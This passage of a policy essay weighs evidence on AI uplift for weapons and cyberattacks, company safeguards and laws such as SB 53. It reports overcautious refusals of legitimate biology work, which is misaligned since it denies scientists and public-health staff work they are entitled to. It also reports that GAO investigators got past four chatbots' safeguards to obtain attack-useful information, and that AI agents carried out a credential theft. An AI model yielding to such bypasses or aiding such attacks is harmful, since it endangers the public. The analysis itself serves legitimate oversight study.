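Novices also struggle to get good answers out of a model. The Virology Capabilities Test, one of the standard written tests, has 322 questions about fixing experiments that have gone wrong. Experts scored 22% on average, novices with AI 28%, and the latest models working alone 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The novices had older models, but Zhang and colleagues found that AI working alone usually beat AI-assisted novices even when the models were from the same period. Experts wrote the test questions in technical language, but a beginner looking at a dish of dying cells may not know which details to mention.

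The models also made mistakes, and beginners couldn't spot them. Joe Torres, who helped lead the Active Site trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". How much these errors contributed to the poor laboratory result matters, because companies can fix a model's errors much more easily than a novice's poor manual skills.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), of SecureBio and RAND, examined the participants' notebooks and chat records in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* In one task, participants had to choose pieces of DNA and a method for joining them before starting any lab work. The original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with choosing correctly, but many of them had also requested wrong pieces. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a combination and method that could work. Twelve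 people completed the task, so the success rate for the lab work may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). The rate for an average novice could be lower, since people who planned well may also have worked more carefully.

Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Participants in the laboratory trial had access to models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and got GPT-5 only in the later weeks. Current models are far more capable. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that these November models wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A repeat of the trial would therefore probably show more uplift, though it's hard to guess how much.

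Better test scores alone wouldn't prove that AI answers add danger. A leading model had already outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test before the laboratory trial began, yet the AI group did no better on the main measure. Newer models also have trouble with the judgement that laboratory work requires. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents real laboratory records and asked them to decide what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria based on the scientists' own decisions. The models often had the necessary knowledge but didn't apply it without a one-sentence hint, which an expert could supply but a beginner probably couldn't.

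AI companies have begun to build tests closer to daily laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces one with 100 routine tasks because earlier tests, which used charts and images chosen for scientific papers, may have missed the ambiguity of real experiments.

### Experts and the newest models

Trained biologists could be more dangerous than novices because they need less help. There appears to be no public laboratory trial of how much AI helps them, so the evidence comes mainly from written plans that AI companies ask experts to produce or grade.

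Anthropic's virology trial of Mythos Preview, an earlier 2026 model, included a comparison group without AI. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the company's findings, gives average scores of 0.27 for that group and 0.68 with the model working as an agent. Another summary gives 0.37 and 0.64. Either increase would be substantial, but plans written with Mythos Preview still averaged 4.3 critical failures, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a higher chance of success in a laboratory.

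Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 relies more on opinion to assess a later model. Experts rated how much the model added on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading specialist). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third chemist gave it 0. The chemistry result can hardly support any policy, because there were so few raters and they disagreed so much.

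Anthropic also had five teams of biologists and AI specialists spend 16 hours designing a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plant disease specialists' plans from the generalists', which suggests AI can make up for missing expertise. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model. But no team worked without AI, so the exercise could not test that belief. The test by GAO, the congressional audit office, had no comparison group either.

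Anthropic ran similar exercises for Mythos 5.2, the current model. In passages the blogger thezvi quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work would take 15 working days without the model, against 16 hours with it, or about seven times as long. But no plan has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Three weeks of extra work would not much hinder a state weapons programme, so the speedup matters most if it lets a small group attempt something it would otherwise have abandoned.

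Anthropic treats its recent models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, but admits it is hard to be fully confident of this. It thinks the models cannot yet replace the rare specialists needed to invent new weapons. It has also judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In August, Anthropic said Fable 5, the public version of that model, gave such people capabilities they "could not find anywhere else". No published result establishes a claim that strong. An outside review by MCNAIR urged the company to run larger tests with people and commission independent risk assessments.

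### Research on banned accounts

Records of misuse supplement experiments on what AI could do for volunteers by showing what people actually want from it. In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases of biologists whose work with Claude could have supported weapons development, along with cases of cybercrime and conventional weapons design. Anthropic believes it was the first private company to publish this kind of evidence about biology.

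In one case, Anthropic's classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application for work to make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. In another, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. The researcher used older, weaker models, and Anthropic estimates that their help was mainly clerical. A third user had Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on pox viruses in about an hour. The last two cases involved venoms and toxins, and the classifier mostly allowed the work because Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from making known weapons.

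These cases are good evidence that scientists linked to foreign states want American models for sensitive research and will hide their identity to get them, but poor evidence of uplift, because the users were working scientists and nobody knows how far they would have got without Claude. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them intended harm, or that Claude is bringing a biological attack closer. It also selected the most notable cases. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

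The grant application on pox viruses illustrates how hard it is for a company to see uplift. Claude probably saved its author days of writing. But the laboratory already had the facilities for dangerous viruses, and the time saved may have made no difference to its work.

A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers to write rocket guidance code, then test-fired a rocket. The test seems to have failed, because the group asked Claude why within hours. Anthropic found no evidence that the group had built a working weapon, and notes that the weapons developers it caught already had hardware and expertise.

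The cyber cases are stronger evidence because the harm occurred and AI did much of the work. Suspected members of a criminal group broke into a software company and then, in about 34 hours, stole more than 2,100 sets of login credentials belonging to over 40 organisations. AI agents carried out nearly all of the theft. The group was already known for large data thefts, so AI didn't create the threat, but it clearly replaced human labour. Anthropic concluded from its study of 832 banned accounts that the most dangerous attackers are now distinguished by how well they coordinate AI tools rather than by technical skill.

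### Attackers who consulted a chatbot

A few attackers are known to have asked chatbots for help. Las Vegas police said that the soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel there in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said that ChatGPT's answers contained publicly available information and warnings against illegal acts. Four months later a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and federal investigators said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives.

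Neither case shows that AI made the attack possible. People built bombs using instructions from library books and websites long before chatbots existed, and both men might have done the same. More attackers will have used a chatbot as chatbots become as common as search engines, even if chatbots never help any of them. Legislators can therefore learn little about uplift from counting such cases.

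Chat logs could provide more evidence of how much an AI answer added to the danger. A log can show what the attacker didn't know beforehand, whether he followed the answer, and whether he had already failed to find it elsewhere. It might also show that he ignored the chatbot or that its mistakes delayed him. But it can't show what he would have done if the chatbot had refused.

Shootings raise a different question, because someone with a gun needs little technical knowledge. The lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge and Florida State University shootings are mostly about whether OpenAI should have recognised a dangerous user or whether ChatGPT encouraged one. A chatbot could contribute to a killing by confirming a lonely person's worst ideas, even if it gave no useful information, and none of the uplift studies measures that effect.

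### Uplift by type of danger

The evidence is too uneven to justify a single rule for all dangerous knowledge.

| Danger | Evidence that AI adds to it | Case for restricting answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-casualty biology | Large gains on computer tasks, small and uncertain ones in the laboratory, and signs of help for experts | Strong, because even a little uplift could cost many lives |
| Chemical weapons | A few expert ratings that disagree | Plausible, mainly because of the possible death toll |
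| Cyberattacks | Real crimes in which AI agents did much of the work | Strong for carrying out attacks, weaker for explaining them |
| Explosives and shootings | Attackers who consulted chatbots, with no comparison | Weak for facts in any library, stronger once a user reveals a plan |
| Self-harm | Little, since the information is easy to find | Depends on encouragement and the user's state of mind more than on knowledge |

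Anthropic gives the main reason for treating biology separately, which is that a virus can spread far beyond its first victims, whereas most weapons have local effects. A legislator could therefore reasonably restrict detailed help with pathogens before anyone has proved that such help adds to the danger, because waiting for proof might allow a pandemic. That argument doesn't extend to a common poison or a home-made bomb, because the possible harm is smaller and a library offers much the same information.

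Even in biology, the evidence supports restrictions on detailed help with dangerous pathogens much better than restrictions on the whole subject. No study has measured uplift from an ordinary explanation of how a toxin affects the body.

### Results that would change the argument

The most useful experiment would be a larger version of the Active Site trial with current models. It would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as the original, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% at the usual level of statistical significance. A third group should use the same models with their normal restrictions, because the difference between restricted and unrestricted AI is the danger that restrictions remove.

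Suppose people with unrestricted AI finished three times as often as the internet group, and people with restricted AI did no better than that group. Free-speech advocates could then no longer argue that chatbots only repeat what is already in libraries, and a government defending a narrow ban would have the evidence it now lacks. Defenders of voluntary safeguards could say that the companies' own restrictions had worked, but they would have to explain why any company should be free to drop them.

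If all three groups finished at about the same rate, supporters of binding rules would have little reason to restrict novices' questions about biology. They would have to show instead that AI helps trained biologists. If restricted AI helped novices as much as unrestricted AI, the refusals would achieve nothing, which would strengthen the case for stricter safeguards or for checking DNA orders.

Such a trial would be slow. METR (2026) reports that the original took four people more than a year of dedicated work, and that a shortage of people able to run such trials was a bigger obstacle than money. Companies would probably have replaced today's models by the time researchers published the results.

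Evidence on explosives and attack planning would be quicker to gather. Investigators could publish a summary of what each attacker asked and check whether an ordinary search gave the same answer. If it usually did, blocking those facts would achieve little, although a company could still have good reason to end a conversation with someone who described a plan to kill. If attackers had repeatedly failed until a chatbot corrected their mistakes, opponents of restrictions would have to accept that a model can make even ordinary facts more dangerous by helping someone use them.

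## Whether company safeguards hold without a legal duty

A legal duty to block dangerous AI answers would achieve little if companies already blocked them and would continue to do so. In spring 2026, auditors working for the US Congress got past the safeguards of the four most widely used chatbots. In July, The Wall Street Journal reported that ChatGPT had explained to members of the public how to make poisons. Supporters of regulation can cite both as evidence that companies need a law. But California's law on frontier models was already in force when the auditors ran their test, so the result could also be evidence against the kind of law legislators have passed so far.

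### The GAO test

GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that the companies did not know about. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, requested it. The agency completed the report on October 16 and released it on November 18.

The investigators used two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic damage. They randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario and hid the chatbots' names in the results. Their requests triggered safeguards, such as refusals, on all four. The investigators got around these safeguards every time with common techniques, which GAO has not published. In less than 12 hours, each chatbot had given them information useful for an attack.

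GAO checked as much of the information as it safely could and judged the plans largely viable. But the investigators had assembled them from the chatbots' replies, outside sources and their own experience, MeriTalk reported. Some replies contained inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. A less experienced planner might not have noticed these errors. OpenAI complained that GAO hadn't consistently separated what ChatGPT contributed from what the investigators added. GAO replied that ChatGPT had still provided information someone could use in an attack.

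GAO also ran only one trial per chatbot, and agreed with Anthropic that this was too few for statistical significance. The chatbots faced different scenarios, so the results cannot be used to rank them. Anthropic also objected that GAO had not measured what a person could find without a chatbot. GAO accepted that this comparison would be useful but considered it outside the scope of the investigation. The test is therefore poor evidence of how much a chatbot adds to what a person could find without one. It is better evidence about the safeguards, because all four chatbots eventually gave help that the companies meant them to refuse.

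Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models and that its safeguards had improved since. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said it had improved "every layer" of its technology, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. SpaceXAI also said it moderates accounts differently and considers the paid US accounts GAO used less risky than free or foreign ones (FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*). This may spare honest customers some refusals, but an attacker in the United States can also buy a subscription. Anthropic said it layers its protections because it assumes any single one can fail. It asked GAO for more detail so it could reproduce the results and fix the weaknesses.

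OpenAI gave the most specific reply. It reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. GPT-6 Astra also refused the prompts behind three responses that OpenAI admitted had fallen short of its policies, FedScoop reported. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the newer model would have passed GAO's test, because OpenAI reused a fixed list of old questions, while an investigator rewrites a question after a refusal.

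### Persistent users

A safeguard that works nearly every time can still fail against someone who keeps asking. If the three bad responses in OpenAI's figures were among the 325 it reviewed, the failure rate was just under 1%. If every request had an independent 1% chance of drawing a dangerous answer, someone who asked 300 times would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one, because the chance of 300 safe answers in a row is 0.99^300, or about 5%.

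| Chance that one request succeeds | Requests before the company stops the user | Chance of at least one dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 300 | 26% |
| 1% | 20 | 18% |

In this example, stopping the user after 20 requests helps more than making the refusals ten times as reliable. The real numbers would differ. An attacker can open another account and learns from each refusal, which raises the chance of success, while a single dangerous answer is rarely a complete plan. Still, the calculation suggests that companies should watch for people who keep trying.

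Company safeguards seem to have worked poorly in GAO's test. Kevin Walsh of GAO said that one company had reviewed more than 300 of the agency's prompts and counted about a third of the replies as refusals, so one customer received roughly a hundred refusals while asking about an attack. IBTimes UK mentions only one account suspension, which came after the testing had ended. Two other companies removed parts of the chat histories, but the auditors couldn't tell whether they did so for safety or by mistake.

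### Poison questions from ordinary users

While GAO's investigators tried to defeat the safeguards, The Wall Street Journal investigated what ChatGPT had told ordinary users, drawing on current and former employees of AI companies, policy advisers and weapons researchers. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises the newspaper's findings. In the summer of 2025, hundreds of people around the world asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons.

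Business Today's *OpenAI's GPT 5 was labelled a high risk AI model* reports that ChatGPT blocked most of these requests but gave some users step-by-step explanations that a person with high-school biology could follow. Specialists in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users after they had received the answers and, as in the Tumbler Ridge case, did not tell the police.

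The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that OpenAI internally flagged GPT-5, its big 2025 upgrade, as high-risk because the model could help people with little education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding troubling answers after the release. The company nevertheless lowered the model's risk rating that autumn, and executives reportedly told staff that models shouldn't say "no" too often, because refusals might block health researchers.

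The executives had a point about health researchers, and a lower rating may have been correct if later tests showed the first was too cautious. The published summaries don't include the reasons for the decision, the number of similar questions OpenAI failed to detect, or how much the accurate answers added to what a library offers. Pearl thinks reliable books are probably still more dangerous than chatbots. But OpenAI alone decided how dangerous GPT-5 was and then changed its mind, and outsiders had to rely on its judgement both times.

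### How companies kept their 2023 promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined whether 16 companies had kept the eight voluntary commitments that President Biden obtained from 2023 onwards. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and assessed each company using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed about three quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

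On average, companies met 53% of the items. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, did worst, with 4. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested their models for every kind of risk the commitments listed, including CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their models' files from theft. This matters for dangerous knowledge because a thief could run a stolen model without its classifiers. The study gives the average score for this commitment as both 17% and 22.9%, but only the lower figure is compatible with eleven zeros and a top score of 66.7%.

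A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. Most of them didn't require companies to publish evidence, and a careful company might well keep its security arrangements secret. High scores are uncertain too. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. They also didn't test whether any model refused a dangerous question.

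The study also can't show whether the promises changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and the eight that signed that September scored 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, the White House mostly obtained promises from companies already doing much of what they promised.

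Wang and colleagues blame much of this uncertainty on the design of the commitments, which were vaguely worded and made nobody responsible for checking compliance. They recommend that companies publish a report on what they did to keep a promise, for instance six months after making it. The 2026 Accord improves on the earlier commitments by requiring an outside auditor, but doesn't require the auditor's findings to be public.

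### Weaker pledges and stronger refusals

The Future of Life Institute compared nine companies in its summer 2026 index, using evidence gathered up to June 3. Its seven reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause if their models approached certain levels of danger. Anthropic had replaced a promise to pause on its own with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors did. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers objected to both this change and OpenAI's clause about rivals' releases because they thought such promises encourage companies to compete by lowering their safety standards.

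A conditional promise can have the opposite effect, like the threats in the earlier example of two companies. OpenAI's clause could keep rivals strict if they believed they would lose their advantage after a careless release. But a promise only to "consider" a pause leaves competitors unsure what they would gain by being careful.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. The grades are therefore best treated as informed opinion. It is easier to verify that companies weakened their pledges, because anyone can compare the old and new documents.

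But those pledges concern whether a company keeps developing a model, and they are a poor guide to what it lets the model say. Anthropic weakened its pause commitment in February 2026, then launched Fable 5 in June with almost all biology blocked. No statute required that restriction, and the company chose to remove much of it in August. On balance, its limits on biology answers over those six months were probably tighter than most of its customers wanted.

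OpenAI has also tightened its safeguards without a legal order. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 the company announced more safety testing because it expected its next models to reach the high-risk level for biology. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*, OpenAI then classified ChatGPT Agent, which can browse websites and carry out tasks, as highly capable in biology. It did so because it saw a risk that the system could meaningfully help novices, without waiting for proof.

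These cases count against the view that companies act only when the law forces them to. They are weaker evidence that companies would do the same if nobody were considering a law. In mid-2025 the European Commission was finishing its code of practice and California's legislature was debating SB 53, so a company that expected binding rules had an extra reason to prepare. The GPT-5 episode came only months later, which shows that a company's willingness to tighten its safeguards at one time does not guarantee that it will be willing later.

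### The first dispute under SB 53

The first public test of a legal duty to follow a safety framework came in February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards to keep such a model from deceiving people or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

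OpenAI denied this, Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. It said the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex could not. OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test of such independence. It relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

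The dispute concerned how a model behaves, but the same problem could arise over a promise to block answers about pathogens. SB 53 gave the Midas Project a legal argument that it would not have had a year earlier, and OpenAI had to defend its reading of its own document with possible penalties at stake. But the law also gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because a vague promise is harder to break. The Future of Life Institute found that companies' danger thresholds are rarely expressed in numbers. This was already true before SB 53, and the law does little to fix it because it lets companies choose their own wording.

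Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, complained that the law requires very little of companies. If OpenAI broke the law, even this modest duty did not make it keep its promise. Otherwise, the company may have complied with a framework that outside readers thought committed it to more.

### Better disclosure and uneven safety

The new laws have so far had their clearest effect on what companies publish. As American and European deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all issued fuller safety frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute. The deadlines seem to have helped, and OpenAI wrote an additional framework specifically to comply. But the institute's reviewers found few independent audits, and at some companies they couldn't tell who had the authority to stop a release.

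There is much less evidence that legal duties have made the companies safer. The institute's overall grades, which combine model tests with judgements about company policy, differ greatly among companies subject to the same law.

| Company | Home jurisdiction | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 | Grade for its safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | United States | C | 2.28 | C+ |
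| Google DeepMind | United States, through Google | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | United States | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | United States | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | European Union | F | 0.33 | F |

Anthropic and xAI both have to comply with SB 53, yet Anthropic leads the table and xAI fails. Mistral, a French company that hasn't published a safety framework, comes last although the EU has the strictest of the Western laws. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models and that users of these models can add the controls they need. The reviewers attributed the modest grades of two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, largely to regulation rather than to the companies' own leadership on safety. DeepSeek faces the same regulation and still failed.

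This is weak evidence that laws don't work. The reviewers finished gathering evidence five months after SB 53 took effect and two months before the European Commission could impose fines. Their grades also cover matters unrelated to dangerous answers, such as military contracts. The institute warns that Chinese and American companies are hard to compare, because Chinese companies tend to follow draft laws and official standards, while American companies tend to make voluntary promises. Still, the table suggests that companies' own choices have mattered more than these laws in their first year or so.

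A better study would compare the same companies' safeguards before and after August 2026, when the EU's power to fine them began. Researchers would still have to separate the effect of fines from that of improvements in the technology. They couldn't easily treat American users as a comparison group, since a company that strengthens a model's safeguards for Europe will usually release the same model elsewhere.

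### Duties that match the failures

A mandate can prevent only the failures it covers, and a company could have fully obeyed both SB 53 and the EU's code and still failed GAO's test. SB 53 didn't cover the answers GAO obtained, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes weapons advice only for CBRN weapons. The subjects that companies must always examine under the EU's code also leave out conventional bombs and physical attacks on a power grid.

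Adding explosives to the list wouldn't necessarily help either, because the companies already wanted their chatbots to refuse. The investigators got through because of technical flaws in the safeguards. A fine can make companies spend more on existing measures, such as reviewing an account after its twentieth refusal, but it can't produce safeguards that nobody knows how to build. GAO's results suggest that the companies could have done more with existing measures, so a duty to monitor persistent users would probably have achieved more than a ban on the answers themselves.

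The GPT-5 case calls for a different duty, which is to explain a lowered risk rating to an outside assessor. The company could still lower the rating, but somebody without a commercial interest would have seen the evidence. The summary that SB 53 requires before a release might not cover a rating that the company changes months later, unless the company committed to that in its framework.

Employees' reports may help keep company safeguards in place. California's law forbids companies to retaliate against employees who report safety risks and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, according to the National Law Review. Employees who win a retaliation suit can recover their legal fees. This protection could matter more than the $1 million penalty, since outsiders learned about ChatGPT's poison answers partly from people inside the industry. The law probably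 wouldn't protect an employee who went straight to a newspaper. Among the nine companies in the institute's index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy.

Legislators could also make covert tests routine. Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress, is considering a requirement for more rigorous safety testing. An agency could give trained investigators a fixed number of hours with each chatbot, run enough trials to compare the results, and repeat the tests every few months with new scenarios so that companies couldn't just prepare for the old ones. This would show whether safeguards were getting better or worse, which GAO's single test and the companies' announcements can't show.

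If private researchers felt safe doing so, they could run many of these tests without any mandate on companies. In 2023 the companies promised the White House that they would reward outsiders who reported flaws, but Wang and colleagues found that eight of the 16 scored zero on that promise. They cite earlier research suggesting that testers hold back because they fear legal action. A law protecting people who test safeguards in good faith and report what they find would place little burden on companies and would not change who decides what a chatbot may say.

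## Whether a rule can separate dangerous answers from legitimate ones

With stricter safeguards, AI models would have helped GAO's investigators less but also refused more legitimate questions. A law could avoid that trade-off only if someone could describe dangerous answers precisely enough for a company to block only those. Nobody can do that yet in biology. Better classifiers will reduce some of the errors, but others will remain because the same text can be safe to give one reader and dangerous to give another.

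### One answer for two readers

Anthropic points out that scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Advice on growing it therefore helps both a vaccine researcher and someone who wants to spread the disease. If both ask in the same words, a classifier that has only the conversation can't tell them apart. Asking users about their purpose doesn't help much, because an attacker can claim to be working on a vaccine.

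Even a human investigation may not reveal intent. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, Anthropic could not determine whether the researchers it cut off meant any harm. It closed their accounts because they had done sensitive research and tried to conceal it.

Someone can also divide a dangerous project into dozens of tasks that each look like ordinary coursework, much as Howard Morland pieced together his hydrogen bomb article from unclassified material. A rule about single answers would allow help with every task. To restrict whole projects, companies would have to keep and study long records of what people ask.

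The wording of a question is also a poor guide to whether answering it is dangerous. *BioSecBench-Refusal* found that refusals followed a request's wording more than the biology behind it. Models refused routine research that contained alarming words and missed many hazards that the wording didn't reveal. A statute that banned answers by keyword would require the same errors.

### Rare attackers among millions of questions

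Because attackers are rare, even an accurate classifier will mostly block honest people. Suppose, for illustration, that people ask a chatbot 100 million biology questions and that 1,000 of them are malicious. A classifier that catches 95% of the malicious questions and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others would stop 950 malicious questions and about 500,000 legitimate ones, so only about one block in 500 would be correct.

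If the company cuts the share of legitimate questions wrongly blocked to 0.05%, the classifier blocks about 50,000 of them, and about one block in 54 is right. For half of the blocks to be right, the classifier could wrongly block only about one legitimate question in 105,000. Catching all 1,000 malicious questions instead of 950 would hardly change these proportions, but it would matter a great deal if one of the 50 missed questions would have led to an attack.

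A classifier that is nearly always wrong when it blocks something may still be worth having if the questions it correctly blocks could lead to enough harm. If each wrong block costs a user $10 in lost time, the first classifier costs honest users about $5,300 for every malicious question it stops, and the second about $530. Suppose one malicious question in a million would otherwise lead to a pandemic costing $1 trillion. Stopping a malicious question is then worth $1 million on average, so both classifiers are worth using. For a common poison described in library books, stopping a malicious question might be worth less than $530, in which case neither classifier would be worth using at the same error rate.

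### Measured error rates

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on classifier errors. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers trained on examples that an AI model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody found a method that reliably defeated the prototype, but it would have refused about 44% of Claude's ordinary traffic. A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, blocked over 95% of a set of bypass attempts, while the model's own training alone blocked 14%. This version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to running costs.

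*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes checks that need much less computing. A very simple program reads signals inside the model as it writes and sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier that uses more computing. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. It used 3.5% as much computing as the previous generation, so it would add less than 1% to the computing needed to run the model if the earlier system added about 24%.

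The reduction in wrong blocks is much less certain than the gains in cost and resistance to attack. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, but their own version of the previous generation flagged only 0.073% of traffic. Most of the apparent fall may therefore come from differences between the two older systems or in how the researchers measured them.

Averages over all traffic also understate how often specialists are wrongly refused, because most people never ask about toxins. If 1% of requests concerned biology and all false blocks were on those requests, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean a 5% rate on biology questions. If each question carried that risk independently, a biologist who asked 20 would have about a 64% chance of at least one false block. Sharma and colleagues found that false blocks increased more noticeably on chemistry-related questions than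 on ordinary traffic.

Error rates also depend on where a company sets the threshold for blocking. Five months after Cunningham and colleagues published their result, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with safeguards that triggered, on average, in less than 5% of sessions, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. That figure is an upper limit, and a session can contain many requests, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier 0.05%. But the company said it had tuned the new safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

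In *RefusalBench*, outside researchers compared companies by giving 19 models 141 protein-design requests in matched sets of three (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026). Each set described the same kind of task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and one from the most tightly controlled category of pathogens and toxins. The models' refusal rates ranged from under 1% to almost 95%.

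A model with a high refusal rate couldn't necessarily tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues measured this ability with Youden's J, the refusal rate for the most dangerous category minus the rate for the harmless one. A model that refuses 90% of the former and 10% of the latter scores 0.8, and one that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, though it ranked seventh by overall refusals and its maker received an F in the Future of Life Institute's safety index. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions. It was no better at detecting dangerous requests, so the drop came mainly from refusing more harmless ones.

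But a high J isn't necessarily good either. The requests about controlled toxins had a legitimate research purpose, such as designing a protein that binds to the toxin, which could be a step toward an antidote. A model that refused them all would score well on J but deny help to the scientists who most need it. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 requests with a plainly harmful aim and no legitimate purpose. Eight of the models refused these at least 95% of the time, but three refused only about 1% of the time. Those three models' low refusal rates are more worrying, because refusing such requests wouldn't hinder legitimate research.

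### Scientists whose work was refused

Many users complained when Fable 5 returned in July 2026. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) describes blocked questions about school biology and a screenshot from the physician Derya Unutmaz, whose request for the top unanswered questions in cancer research the model had apparently refused. The model's own notice described the safeguards as "intentionally broad". These complaints show that the safeguards can block questions far removed from weapons, but they are weak evidence of how often refusals happen, because people rarely post screenshots of ordinary helpful answers.

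Anthropic's August update dealt with many questions of this kind, but the problem has returned in other models. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a researcher asking several models how to remove human cells from patient samples to make infections easier to identify. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the older Opus 5 and the open-weight models answered. A molecular biologist rated the best open-weight answers above Opus 5's. The comparison used only one question, and the biologist who wrote it was the only judge. But the refusal is hard to defend as caution if the company's previous model answers the same question.

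Wrong refusals can endanger people too. Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Claude's restrictions interfered with the work of researchers at the CDC, the US public health agency, during a hantavirus outbreak. Few users are more clearly legitimate than a public health agency, and delay does the most harm during an outbreak, though the article gives no figure for the time lost.

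### A proof about perfect guards

Engineers can keep reducing how often forbidden outputs get through and permitted ones get blocked, but for some rules they can never eliminate both errors. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, November 2026) proves exactly when a perfect guard, one that makes neither error, is possible. A guard is any program that reads a prompt and an output and always reaches a decision to block or pass the output. A policy is a set of forbidden outputs. If a model can produce every possible finite text, a perfect guard is possible only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can take any text and correctly report, after a finite number of steps, whether the policy forbids it.

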